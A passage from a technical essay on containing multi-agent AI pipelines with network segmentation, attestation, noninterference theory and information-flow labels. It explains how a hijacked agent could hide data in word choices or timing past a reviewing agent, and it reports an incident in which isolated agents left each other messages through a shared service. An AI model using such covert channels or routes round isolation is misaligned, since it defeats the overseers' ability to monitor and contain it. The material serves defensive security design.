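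SAGA has a larger gap as a way to enforce a communication graph, because the agents exchange messages directly and the receiving agent's own software checks the token. This protects an honest receiver from unwanted senders, but if an attacker controlled both Reader and Publisher, Publisher could skip the check. Connexin's separate networks would block that connection, so SAGA's tokens work better as an addition to segmentation than as a replacement for it.

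Like Connexin's relay, the Provider is part of the trusted computing base. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) showed that a compromised Provider could register agents with no verified human behind them, or give extra keys to agents that a policy excludes. Laws and colleagues built a version in which several copies of the Provider must agree on every decision, so no single compromised copy can do this. It achieved about 1% of the original throughput on the most common requests. Monitoring the Provider's logs kept about 95%, and sending it test requests to check its answers kept about 85%, but both methods detect violations rather than prevent them. They also propose a hybrid that reserves the slower, replicated version for the most sensitive agents.

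### Attestation

An agent keeps its valid identity after an attacker hijacks it. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) describes this problem at scientific computing centres, where an agent runs under its user's account, so the centre's access controls cannot distinguish an action the user requested from one prompted by hostile text in a log file.

One response is attestation, in which a system produces evidence about its own state or behaviour for others to verify. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system that applies attestation to agents on shared scientific computers. Each agent gets a profile of the files, network destinations and tools its task requires. A probe in the operating system's kernel records what the agent opens, runs and connects to. Every second, software on that machine sends a signed summary to a central verifier,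 which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, remove its file access, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

AEGIS detected all four attacks in all three trials of each, and raised no alerts during six harmless workflows. In one attack, the first agent left data in a shared file for a second agent to send out. Checking each agent separately could miss this, so the verifier also looks for files that one agent writes and another soon reads.

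The median detection time was about 500 ms, mainly because the attacks in the test began halfway through each one-second interval. Before detection, the attacks sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes, which is little of a genomics dataset but enough for a customer's address or a cryptographic key. In a separate controlled test, AEGIS missed one of the four attacks unless it searched for known injection patterns, a feature that is off by default. If an agent's profile permits too much, AEGIS treats anything the agent does within it as normal. AEGIS is useful as a second layer because it observes behaviour that a list of links doesn't cover, but it can't replace the relay, which blocks forbidden messages before delivery.

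### When the agents belong to different organisations

All these designs assume that somebody can run the relay, the Provider or the verifier for every agent. When the restaurant manager's agent orders from a supplier's agent through A2A, nobody can do that for both agents. The restaurant can control which of its own agents contact the supplier and what they send. It can't see where the supplier's agent sends the information next, so it would be safest to treat that agent as linked to everyone.

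A2A does little to close this gap. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) converted version 1.0.0 of its specification into a formal model of 37 states and 76 transitions, and found eleven attacks that would work even if every party followed all the rules and turned on every optional safeguard. A2A establishes identity separately for each connection, so if the supplier's agent passes the order to a wholesaler's agent, the wholesaler can verify the supplier but not the restaurant. An agent also describes its own skills on its card. A signature on the card can show who made those claims, but nothing in the protocol verifies that they are true.

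In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) propose that each organisation issue certificates to its own agents and exchange only public keys with its partners. This requires no central authority, and an organisation can vouch only for its own agents. The certificate can also record the agent's approved model and tools and a fingerprint of its system prompt. The calling agent's computer then reports what it is running, and the receiver checks that report against the certificate.

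In tests, using all of these defences together raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%, but the effect varied widely by type of attack. Checking the configuration raised the share of model substitutions stopped from 0% to 100%, and of altered system prompts from 27% to 100%. The share of prompt injections stopped barely changed, from 51% to 52%, because a hijacked agent still has the right certificate, model and prompt. For collusion, in which one request combined private records from two offices, the share rose only from 31% to 32%. A legitimate task can look exactly the same, so ATI flags such requests for review without blocking them. The tests simulated all the organisations in a single process and used small, old models such as GPT-4o-mini. The results for attacks that depended on a model's refusal are therefore weak evidence about current agents, but the certificate checks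 don't depend on the model.

The configuration report comes from the caller's own computer, so it can reveal tampering with an honest partner's agent, but a dishonest partner can falsify it. This limitation is hard to avoid. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that SPIRE's method also depends on knowing and controlling the infrastructure where a workload runs.

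The same boundary limits investigations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a shared identity system and a tamper-evident log in which each organisation signs the record of its own agents' actions. A signature shows that the organisation stands by its record, but the record could still be false. The report also describes a purchasing agent with a $20,000 limit. During several days of negotiation, its owner lowers the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to a purchase above the new limit. Inside one organisation, an operator could often reverse the mistake, but here the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

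These proposals leave open some questions that are only partly technical. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises two: who may vouch for an agent's role to an organisation that has never dealt with its owner, and whose records should count when a chain of agents causes harm. The technical components exist, but nobody has yet combined them into a workable standard.

### Evidence from ordinary networks

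Even with reliable identities, segmentation may contain a compromised agent less well than the number of blocked connections suggests. *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) compared flat and microsegmented versions of two real networks, a university's with 300 machines and a care organisation's with 238. Below, "reachable pairs" means the same for machines as it does for agents.

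| Measure | University | Care organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted direct connections, flat | 90,000 | 56,644 |
| Permitted direct connections, segmented | 4,045 | 3,007 |
| Fall in direct connections | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Fall in reachable pairs | 5.6% | 27.3% |

Microsegmentation removed about 95% of the direct connections in both networks, but most machines could still reach most others through a chain of connections. This was mainly because shared services, such as the user directory, backups and name lookup, stayed connected to a large part of the network. The university had more of these services, and the number of reachable pairs of machines fell less there.

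Longer chains still make an attacker's work harder. For the university, Basta and colleagues also combined the firewall rules with a scan for known vulnerabilities to find possible attack paths. Segmentation cut the number of shortest paths by 99.7%, from about 1.6 million to 3,455, and doubled their average length from five steps to ten. But the easiest attack still took two steps, and the estimated risk to each machine fell by only 20% on average, because segmentation fixed none of the vulnerabilities.

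The researchers calculated these results from network data and did not test either network with an attack. They assumed that every machine in the flat network could connect to every other on any port, which makes the improvement look larger. One of them worked for ditno, a company that sells microsegmentation. That makes the small fall in reachable pairs more convincing, since it counts against the company's product.

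Segmentation may also help detect attacks. *Micro-Segmentation Anomaly Detection in Zero-Trust Software-Defined Network Fabrics* (Joseph, 2025) tested two detection models on simulated traffic. Adding each connection's segment to the data raised the models' F1 scores, which account for both missed attacks and false alarms, from 0.90 to 0.94 and from 0.92 to 0.95. The data with and without segment information also labelled anomalies differently, so the segment information may not account for the whole gain.

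The clearest lesson for agents is to count reachable pairs as well as blocked links, and to look for components that connect to everything. Fewer than half of the possible pairs in the six-agent graph are still reachable, which is better than in either real network, because its links run one way and no shared service passes text freely. If all six agents could read and write one shared notes file, every pair would be reachable again.

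Longer chains probably protect networks of agents less than they protect ordinary networks. In an ordinary network, an attacker usually needs a vulnerability or a stolen password to reach each new machine. Between agents, a permitted message may be enough if the next model follows the instruction inside it.

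## Can information pass between agents that have no direct link?

Records may not contact Publisher directly, but a customer's address can get from Records to Publisher in four permitted messages, through Planner, Coder and Reviewer. Records and Publisher are one of 14 pairs in the graph where information can get from the first agent to the second. If every link also carries replies, this becomes true of all 30 pairs, and a hostile comment on the published site could travel from Publisher back to Records.

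Reachability shows only that information can travel between agents, but it often does, even without an attacker. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, took 485 business, finance, healthcare and legal scenarios involving confidential details, added agents with no right to those details, and recorded what reached them. In runs with seven agents and no attacker, a protected detail reached an added agent in 35.3% of scenarios when one coordinator directed six workers, 44.1% when every agent could message every other, and 49.9% in a two-level hierarchy. The share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure stayed near 60% in every arrangement, so the arrangement mostly changed who received the details.

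The hierarchy leaked to added agents more often than the full network despite having far fewer links, so the number of links is a poor guide to leakage. These figures come mainly from one model, Qwen3-32B, and one software framework, and changing the framework alone could change leakage 150-fold. In longer conversations, agents disclosed the protected detail in 25.9% of turns that researchers scripted as requests for confirmation, but in less than 3% of every other kind of turn. This is another reason to keep links one-way, so that Planner can't ask Records to confirm an address.

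Separating two agents by more links somewhat reduces how much information passes between them. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) arranged six agents running Llama-3.1-70B in a chain with two-way links. They gave one agent a document containing personal details and had another try to collect them by pretending to need them for a shared task. When the document holder was at one end of the chain, the collector recovered 21.8% of the details from one link away, 6.4% from three, 3.5% from four (the distance between Records and Publisher) and 1.3% from five. But the test used only 104 personal details and older models, and the agents in between were not told to pass the details on. A hijacked agent could copy an address word for word, so a long chain is not a dependable barrier.

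### Noninterference

Under a precise standard that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed in 1982, Records is noninterfering with Publisher if nothing Records does can change what Publisher later observes.

The definition compares two runs of the same system. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, treats the system as a machine that starts in a fixed state and processes a sequence of actions *α*. For an agent *v*, purge(*α*, *v*) is the sequence left after deleting every action by an agent that may not influence *v*. If obs<sub>*v*</sub>(*α*) is what *v* observes after the sequence *α*, the system is secure when

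obs<sub>*v*</sub>(*α*) = obs<sub>*v*</sub>(purge(*α*, *v*))

for every agent and every sequence. The definition does not depend on how a leak happens. A file, an error message or a full queue all count, provided they appear in the model of the system.

This works for military secrecy levels, where permissions are transitive. If information may flow from public to secret and from secret to top secret, it may also flow from public to top secret. The six-agent policy is not transitive if the organisation decides that Records may influence Publisher only through Reviewer. Records, Planner and Coder have no direct link to Publisher, so the purge deletes everything they do. Publisher would then have to observe the same thing whether or not Coder had written any code, which makes the pipeline useless. Adding "Records may influence Publisher" to the policy would fix that, but it would also allow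 a direct connection.

Rushby's example is a device that encrypts messages before sending them over a network. The body of each message must pass through the encryption unit, while the header, which the network must be able to read, goes through a separate bypass. The incoming side has to influence the outgoing side, but only by those two routes.

Policies like this need intransitive noninterference, which Haigh and Young formulated satisfactorily in 1987. Their purge keeps an action if a series of later actions, each along a permitted link, could have carried its effect to the observer. For example, suppose these events happen in order:

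1. Records sends Planner an address.
2. Planner sends Coder a task.
3. Coder sends Reviewer a code change.
4. Reviewer sends Publisher the approved change.
5. Records sends Planner another address.
6. Planner sends Coder another task.

For Publisher, the new purge keeps events 1 to 4 and deletes events 5 and 6, because Reviewer does nothing after event 4. Publisher's observations may therefore depend on the address in event 1 but not on the address in event 5.

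Rushby accepted this definition but argued that Haigh and Young's theorem for verifying real systems was probably either false or of very little use. He replaced it with another theorem and had a computer check the proof.

In 2007, Ron van der Meyden found a weakness in the definition itself. His lecture *Applications to Security* gives an example with two secret sources, each with its own mediator, and one receiver. The sources could be a medical agent and a billing agent, each with its own reviewer, with both reviewers sending to Publisher. The medical agent acts first, then the billing agent, and then each reviewer sends something on. The purge keeps all four actions in their original order, so the definition allows Publisher to learn which agent acted first. The reviewers couldn't work this out even by pooling all they had seen, so Publisher can learn something that did not come through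 them. A relay could cause this leak if it kept one log for all the agents and showed Publisher the entries once both reviewers had acted.

Van der Meyden's repair, TA-security, builds up what each agent may know one action at a time. When agent *b* performs action *a* after the sequence *α*, the most that *v* may know is

ta<sub>*v*</sub>(*αa*) = (ta<sub>*v*</sub>(*α*), ta<sub>*b*</sub>(*α*), *a*) if *b* may influence *v*, and ta<sub>*v*</sub>(*α*) otherwise.

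So *v* can gain only the action itself and whatever *b* could already have known. The system is secure if any two sequences that give *v* the same permitted knowledge also look the same to *v*. Publisher can no longer learn the order of events from reviewers who could not have known it. Van der Meyden (2015) also proved that Rushby's verification conditions are sound and complete for TA-security, so proofs that use them also rule out this leak.

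According to *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016), several large projects have formally verified intransitive policies for separation kernels, which are small operating-system cores that keep programs apart. A simple relay might be small enough to verify in a similar way.

Language models make leaks harder to rule out because their outputs are usually partly random. In *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems*, Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang (2012) found that a proof can ignore collusion between observers when a system is deterministic, but not when chance affects its behaviour. Suppose Reader and Coder each see a queue that is long or short at random, but the two queues match only when Records is busy. Neither agent learns anything from its own queue, so checking each agent separately would find no leak, but the two can tell whether Records is busy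 by comparing queue lengths.

### What a mediating agent has to do

An intransitive policy controls only the route that information takes between agents. If Reviewer forwards every message unchanged, the customer's address reaches Publisher without violating the policy. Rushby calls what mediators such as Reviewer must do "a separate problem".

Engelhardt and colleagues describe how to split a security proof into two parts for a pair of secure computers that communicate over the internet through encryption components. One part shows that secret data can leave only through those components. The other shows that the components properly encrypt everything they send, and possibly that they keep traffic steady so that an eavesdropper learns nothing from its timing.

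With six agents, it is easy to check whether information from Records must pass through Reviewer to reach Publisher. Removing Reviewer from the graph leaves no route from Records to Publisher, but there would be one if somebody added a link from Coder to Publisher. The organisation should run the same check for every exit, including Reader's access to the web, which bypasses Reviewer if links carry replies.

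Reviewer's own job is harder to verify. Someone has to specify what may pass, such as code changes that contain no customer data, and then show that Reviewer enforces this rule even when the text it reads contains instructions to break it. Nobody can currently guarantee that for a language model. A safer design enforces the rule with ordinary software on the link from Reviewer to Publisher. The software could accept only code changes in a fixed format and reject any that contain a value from the customer database. This would block an exact copy of a customer's address, but not an address that Coder had converted into a list of numbers.

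Ogundoyin and Ikram tested a filter, RECONS, that looks for protected details in a message, checks whether the recipient may have them, and disguises or removes them if not. It cut unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to about 29% and let through 94.1% of the permitted disclosures. Redacting every detected detail, whoever the recipient was, cut unauthorised disclosure only slightly further, to about 28%, but let through just 20.5% of the permitted disclosures. Of the remaining leaks, 95.5% happened because the detector missed the detail, which a better rule about recipients can't fix. This is a strong argument for labelling data at its source, so that the check doesn't depend on recognising a secret from its wording.

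### Shared services as hidden links

Agents don't need to send each other messages if they can use the same storage. Rushby proved a theorem that turns this into a practical check. List everything each agent can alter and everything each agent can observe. If agent *u* can alter anything that agent *v* can observe, there is a link from *u* to *v*, and the policy has to permit it:

alter(*u*) ∩ observe(*v*) ≠ ∅ implies *u* may influence *v*.

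If the policy permits every link found this way, and the reference monitor enforces the access rights correctly, the system satisfies intransitive noninterference.

Three agents with no network connections between them can still exchange information if they can all read and write the same database. Each can leave text for the other two, so the database creates six one-way links, the most that three agents can have. A network diagram would show only the three permitted connections to the database.

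A shared file can let information pass between agents even when only one of them can write to it. Suppose all six agents in the pipeline can read a notes file, but only Coder can write to it. The file adds links from Coder to Reader, Records, Planner and Publisher, and the number of reachable pairs rises from 14 to 21. Records can then get an address to Reader through Planner, Coder and the file, and Reader can send it to any website. If none of the agents can change the file, it adds no links.

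In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

OpenAI concluded in its technical report on the incident that blocking direct internet access is not enough when agents can reach shared services that provide "transitive paths" to other systems. The report sets out these changes to network isolation and supporting services:

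- OpenAI is limiting outbound connections from its research clusters to approved destinations. This includes closing indirect routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links.
- High-risk workloads get no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a service that supplies cached web content where a task needs it.
- High-risk code has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with one layer of network controls at the sandbox and a separate layer across the cluster.
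- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can still reach.
- Gateways and independent firewalls enforce the limits, with a bar on workloads changing their own network boundaries, and monitoring looks for intrusions, outgoing data and unusual traffic volumes.

With the two layers of network control, a flaw in the sandbox alone should no longer open a route out. OpenAI was still making several of the changes when it published the report, and it gave no test results for the new design. In an earlier, narrower repair on July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed a shared credential from new workloads and restricted the requests agents could make to the service, but agents were leaving each other messages there again by July 8.

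Most of the changes deal with routes out of the research environment, and OpenAI says less about links between sandboxes. Those links need a separate check because the cached web service could connect two agents even if neither can reach the internet. This would happen if one agent's request could change what the other receives or how quickly it arrives. OpenAI could prevent this by giving each workload its own cache or by serving a fixed collection of pages, but either would make the service more expensive or less useful.

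### Covert channels

Agents with no shared files may still share a processor, a disk or a queue. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to stop the program from leaking that data to its owner. He divided the possible leaks into three categories:

- Storage channels use anything that the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file.
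- Legitimate channels use outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, since the amount charged could encode some of the customer's data.
- Covert channels use effects that nobody intended for communication. A program can alternate between heavy computation and heavy disk use, and an accomplice on the same machine can read the signal from changes in the machine's performance.

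Permitted messages between agents are legitimate channels, and free text can hide a lot of data. If a report has 20 places where Coder could use either of two equally good words, Coder's choices can encode 20 bits without looking odd to Reviewer. Coder can encode more data in the time it sends the report, which is a covert channel.

Fixing bugs does not remove these channels. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. For example, a scheduler that correctly gives idle processor time to whichever agent needs it also lets each agent notice how busy the others are.

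Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably, usually in bits per second. A signal with *N* distinguishable values carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits, so a plain yes or no carries one. Noise reduces this. If a sender makes *r* yes-or-no signals per second and the receiver misreads each one independently with probability *p*, the capacity is

*C* = *r* × [1 + *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)].

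Suppose the relay's receipts reveal whether Coder's queue is full, and Coder can change this twice a second. If Planner misreads 10% of the signals, the capacity is about 1.06 bits per second. Sending a 50-character address, at 8 bits per character, would take a little over six minutes. Random delays that raise the error rate to 40% would increase this to almost two hours. The capacity reaches zero only at an error rate of 50%, when Planner's readings are no better than guesses. Lampson noted that a suitable code can get information through reliably however small the program's effect on the system, unless the effect is zero.

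To close a covert channel completely, the customer has to decide everything the program puts into it, and the operating system has to enforce that decision. Lampson suggested slowing the program down or generating unnecessary disk activity to hide its real behaviour. An operator of agents could give each one a fixed share of processor time, whether or not the agent uses it, and have the relay deliver equal-sized messages at fixed times, filling empty slots with dummy messages. These measures waste capacity and slow the agents' work.

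To block every channel, an operator would first have to find them all. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could do this for even a moderately complex system. A noninterference proof can't guarantee that every channel has been found, because it covers only what its model includes. Rushby's model has no clock, so the proof can't rule out leaks that depend purely on timing.

This is why operators usually narrow covert channels instead of eliminating them. Lampson proposed limiting their capacity as a cheaper option for customers who can accept some leakage. Whether a limit is good enough depends on the secret. If a relay delivers messages once a minute and the only signal left is whether a slot is full or empty, the channel carries at most one bit per minute. At that rate, a million addresses of 50 characters would take about 760 years to leak. A 256-bit cryptographic key would take less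 than four and a half hours, and a prearranged signal to start some action would take only one minute. If agents must not exchange even that much, the safest option is to run them on separate machines with no services in common.

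## How do labels on data control what the permitted links carry?

The list of five links treats every message from Records to Planner alike, whether it contains a customer's address or only the number of customers. Labels let the monitor distinguish the two messages if anything an agent makes from labelled data inherits the label. Using labels this way requires rules for where each label may flow and how labels combine.

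### Denning's lattice

Ordinary access control decides who may open a file, but not what happens to the contents afterwards. In the 1993 tutorial *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu gives an example in which Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick opens it in a text editor that Harry wrote, and the editor secretly copies the file and gives Harry access to the copy. Every step follows the access rules, because the copy belongs to Dick and programs Dick runs may share his files.

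Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), proposed a way to control the copies too. The model has a finite set of labels, a rule about which labels data may move between, and a way to combine labels. Write *A* → *B* if data labelled *A* may flow to a place labelled *B*. The join, *A* ⊔ *B*, is the label for anything made from both *A* data and *B* data. If an agent combines inputs labelled *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>*n*</sub>, it may send the result to a place labelled *B* only if

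*A*<sub>1</sub> ⊔ *A*<sub>2</sub> ⊔ … ⊔ *A*<sub>*n*</sub> → *B*.

Denning argued that a consistent set of labels should form a lattice, with these properties:

- Data may always flow to a place with the same label, and permissions chain together. If *A* → *B* and *B* → *C*, then *A* → *C*.
- Two labels that can flow to each other are really one label.
- There is a lowest label, such as "public", that can flow anywhere.
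- The join is the least restrictive label that both inputs can flow to. A place that may receive *A* data and *B* data separately may also receive a mixture of them.

Because permissions chain together, every sequence of flows obeys the rule if each flow does, so the monitor can check one message at a time. A bare list of links lacks this property, as the nine longer chains showed. However, a lattice cannot express "from Records to Publisher, but only through Reviewer". Sandhu notes that designers usually handle such policies as exceptions outside the lattice.

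Information can also flow when nobody sends anything. Denning gives the example of a program that sets *b* to 0 if *a* is 0. If *b* starts as 1, anyone who reads it later can tell whether *a* was 0, even if the program never changed *b*. In the same way, if Planner asks Coder for a refund page only when a customer has complained, Coder learns something even when Planner sends no request.

A compiler can trace such dependencies in ordinary code, but nobody can yet reliably trace which words in a language model's context affected its output. The cautious approach is to keep one label for the whole agent, raise it to the join of the labels on everything the agent has read, and put it on everything the agent sends. ADEPT-50, an operating system from the late 1960s, did much the same for programs. It raised a program's label according to the files the program opened and never lowered it.

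### Secrecy and trust

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known secrecy rules in the 1970s. A program may read only data at or below its own secrecy level, and may write only to places at or above that level. Sandhu explains that the second rule applies to programs but not to people. The organisation trusts a person with secret clearance to write a public document without putting secrets in it, but a program might contain hidden hostile code. The second rule should also apply to a language model that reads text from strangers.

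Secrecy rules alone don't prevent prompt injection. They let a program with no clearance write to a secret file, so it can corrupt data it can't read. Among the six agents, they would let Reader send any web page to Records. Kenneth Biba's integrity model covers this case by reversing the direction of the restriction, so data may not flow from a less trusted source to a place that requires a more trusted one.

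A system can apply both sets of rules by giving each piece of data a secrecy level and a trust level. With two levels of each, there are four labels. The table shows whether data with the row's label may flow to a place with the column's label.

| From \ To | Public, trusted | Public, untrusted | Confidential, trusted | Confidential, untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, trusted | yes | yes | yes | yes |
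| Public, untrusted | no | yes | no | yes |
| Confidential, trusted | no | no | yes | yes |
| Confidential, untrusted | no | no | no | yes |

The join of two labels has their higher secrecy level and their lower trust level. Data that is both confidential and untrusted is the most restricted, because it may flow only to places with the same label.

Organisations can add more levels, or categories such as one per project, but they rarely need every combination. Sandhu describes a lattice, based on military practice, with four secrecy levels and eight categories. It used 21 of the 1,024 possible labels.

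### What happens to the six agents

Suppose Reader supplies public, untrusted web text and Records supplies confidential, trusted customer records. Planner, Coder and Reviewer start with the labels public and trusted, and may accept data with any label. Publisher accepts only public, trusted data, because whatever it receives goes on the organisation's website.

| Step | Message | Label on the message | Result |
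|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reader sends Planner a web page | Public, untrusted | Planner becomes public, untrusted |
| 2 | Records sends Planner a customer record | Confidential, trusted | Planner becomes confidential, untrusted |
| 3 | Planner sends Coder a task | Confidential, untrusted | Coder becomes confidential, untrusted |
| 4 | Coder sends Reviewer a code change | Confidential, untrusted | Reviewer becomes confidential, untrusted |
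| 5 | Reviewer sends Publisher the approved change | Confidential, untrusted | The monitor refuses the message |

The refusal in step 5 protects the customer even if Coder has turned the address into a list of numbers. But the monitor would also refuse a change that contained no customer data. Either of the first two messages alone would have caused this, because the web page makes the change untrusted and the customer record makes it confidential. Since Reader and Records are the only agents that send to Planner, Publisher can't receive anything that Planner starts after hearing from either of them.

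This is label creep, the steady spread of restrictive labels until they block harmless operations too. It gets worse the longer an agent runs. If Planner keeps its memory overnight, the monitor will refuse even a spelling correction the next morning. Restarting Planner with an empty context would justify a fresh label only if it can't read its old notes. An agent's files survive a restart on platforms such as Agyn, so those files would have to keep their labels.

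Two-way links would make label creep worse. If Planner could reply to Reader, Reader would become confidential as well. It could then not fetch any web page, because the request itself leaves the organisation.

Label creep also appears in tests with language models. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) found that strict label checks cut the share of ordinary tasks their agent completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because the checks stopped untrusted tool outputs from influencing trusted actions.

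An operator can choose where the refusal happens by limiting how far an agent's label may rise. If Planner's label may rise no higher than "public, untrusted", the monitor refuses the customer record in step 2. Planner can then keep working on public material, but it can't do any task that needs customer data. The monitor would still refuse the finished change at Publisher, because the limit on Planner's label doesn't make the change trusted.

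### Who may relax a label

For anything to reach Publisher, somebody has to declassify it, which relaxes its secrecy label, and endorse it, which raises its trust label. Declassifying a code change requires good reason to believe that it reveals nothing about customers, while endorsing it requires good reason to believe that it does what it should, perhaps from tests and a person's review. Declassification is riskier while the change is untrusted, because a hostile web page may have influenced which customer data went into it.

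In early systems, only a central security officer could relax labels. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, gave this power to the data's owners. Each label contains one or more policies, each naming an owner and the readers that owner allows. The join of two labels keeps every owner's policy, so only readers whom all the owners allow may read the combined data. Owners can relax only their own policies.

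Their medical example shows how this works. Researchers (*R*) want to analyse patient data with software from a statistics company (*S*). They label the data {*R*: *R*, *S*}, which means that *R* owns the policy and allows *R* and *S* to read the data. The software combines it with the company's private database, labelled {*S*: *S*}. The result has the label

{*R*: *R*, *S*; *S*: *S*}.

Only the company is on both lists of readers, so at first the researchers can't read their own result. The company then removes its policy from the result, leaving {*R*: *R*, *S*}, which lets the researchers read it. The company hasn't had to release its database, and it can't give the patient data to anybody else because the researchers' policy still applies. The researchers may later remove their own policy and publish the findings, if the study has enough patients that nobody can identify any of them from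 the results.

The same labels would suit agents from different organisations. A restaurant's agent and a supplier's agent could combine stock levels with private prices, and neither company could send the result to a wholesaler without the other's consent. But Myers and Liskov assume the data stays on computers that reliably enforce the labels, and the restaurant doesn't control the supplier's computers.

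Their system also checks most labels at compile time. This avoids a problem with run-time checks, which can reveal information about the data when they fail. A language model has no source code in which a programmer could label each variable, so agents need a method that works without looking inside the program.

### Labels that the program can't change

Three research systems of the 2000s enforced labels on whole programs from outside. The first was Asbestos, which Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*, described in 2005. The operating system's kernel keeps two labels for each running program. The send label records what the program has been exposed to, and the receive label sets the most it may accept. Program *P* may send a message to program *Q* if

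send(*P*) → receive(*Q*),

and delivery changes *Q*'s send label to send(*Q*) ⊔ send(*P*). The five steps in the table above follow these two rules, with the monitor in place of the kernel.

Asbestos may report success to the sender even when it drops a message. Otherwise, the receiving program could signal to the sender by changing its own labels so that some messages arrived and others didn't. The fixed receipt from the relay serves the same purpose.

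Automatically raising labels opens another leak. Suppose a program holding a secret bit sends a helper a message if the bit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The message raises the helper's label, so the kernel drops the helper's next routine message to a public program. The public program learns the bit from the missing message. Krohn and Tromer, in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, argue that Asbestos is inherently open to fast covert channels for this kind of reason.

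HiStar and Flume avoid this leak by requiring a program to request a higher label before it reads more restricted data. In the example, the helper never requests one, so the kernel drops the secret message and the helper's routine message always arrives. A relay for agents could copy this by having Planner ask for confidential messages at fixed times, whether or not any are waiting.

HiStar attaches a label to every object the kernel manages, including files, areas of memory and network devices. *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2011) demonstrates it with ClamAV, a virus scanner with more than 40,000 lines of code. The scanner must read private files, and a flaw in it could let an attacker steal them. On HiStar, reading a private file gives the scanner a secrecy label that cuts it off from the network and from the program that downloads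 updates. A separate program of 110 lines has the right to remove that label, and it passes the scanner's report to the user. If the small program and HiStar's kernel work correctly, the scanner can't leak the files, whatever flaws it has.

A similar program could sit between Reviewer and Publisher, but its task would be much harder. The scanner's report can safely contain private data because it goes back to the person who owns the files, but Publisher's output goes to everyone, so a program that declassifies code changes has to determine whether they contain private data. Something narrower, such as a yes-or-no answer or a total covering thousands of customers, would be easier to declassify.

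*Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) brought this approach to ordinary Linux with a system called Flume. Flume runs programs under a reference monitor that handles most of their requests to the operating system. It separates the right to add a mark to a label from the right to remove it. An organisation could let every agent add "confidential" to its own label, so that it can read customer data, but let only the declassifier remove that mark. Similarly, it could let every agent remove "trusted" from its own label, but let only the endorser add it.

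To test Flume, Krohn and colleagues adapted a 91,000-line wiki program. They changed about 1,000 lines and moved the security rules into a separate module of about the same size. Reading pages became 43% slower and editing them 34% slower. Similar delays would probably matter less to agents, which often wait several seconds for a model to respond. A bigger disadvantage is that Flume's trusted computing base includes the whole Linux kernel, so it is many times larger than that of a purpose-built system such as HiStar.

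### Carrying labels between machines

An operating system can enforce labels only on its own machine, so agents on several machines need a way to pass labels along with their messages. Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières, in *Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control*, built a system called DStar for this in 2008. Each machine runs one exporter, the only program there that sends or receives DStar messages over the network. Every message has its own label, and DStar delivers it only if

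sender's label → message's label → receiver's label.

The exporter on the sender's machine enforces the first half of the rule, and the exporter on the receiver's machine enforces the second. The sender can't attach a false label because the exporter checks the label against the operating system's records. Agents need the same protection because if Planner wrote the label into the text of its message, an injected instruction could tell it to write "public".

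The rule works only if both exporters enforce it. Whoever creates a category of secret data chooses which machines' exporters to trust with it, since DStar has no central authority to decide this. An exporter won't send that data to any other machine. An attacker who takes over one machine can misuse only the data that its exporter was trusted to handle. DStar also runs on ordinary Linux, but its security there depends on all the software on the machine.

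DStar would therefore let the restaurant limit what data the supplier could leak, for example by allowing the supplier's machine to receive stock levels but never staff records. The restaurant would still have to trust the supplier with the stock levels.

### Does the shape of the graph affect label creep?

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used a simulator, with no language model, to study how much an organisation can reduce label creep by rearranging its agents. A simulated task usually had 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. The simulator divided the calls at random among five agents and marked some as sensitive. An agent that made a sensitive call, or received or passed on sensitive material, kept the high-sensitivity label for the rest of the task, and nothing could declassify data.

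The study measured loss as the share of tool calls that introduced the high-sensitivity label or ran under it. Some loss is unavoidable, so the researchers also calculated the loss for an ideal graph, which had a direct link wherever one agent needed another's result and no other links. Excess loss is an arrangement's loss minus the ideal graph's loss.

The study compared the ideal graph with nine others: a mesh linking every agent directly to every other, a ring, a star, a hierarchy and five random graphs. The star had an extra orchestrator at its centre, and the hierarchy had two managers and a supervisor above the five working agents. With four sensitive calls, excess loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring, while the mesh matched the ideal graph.

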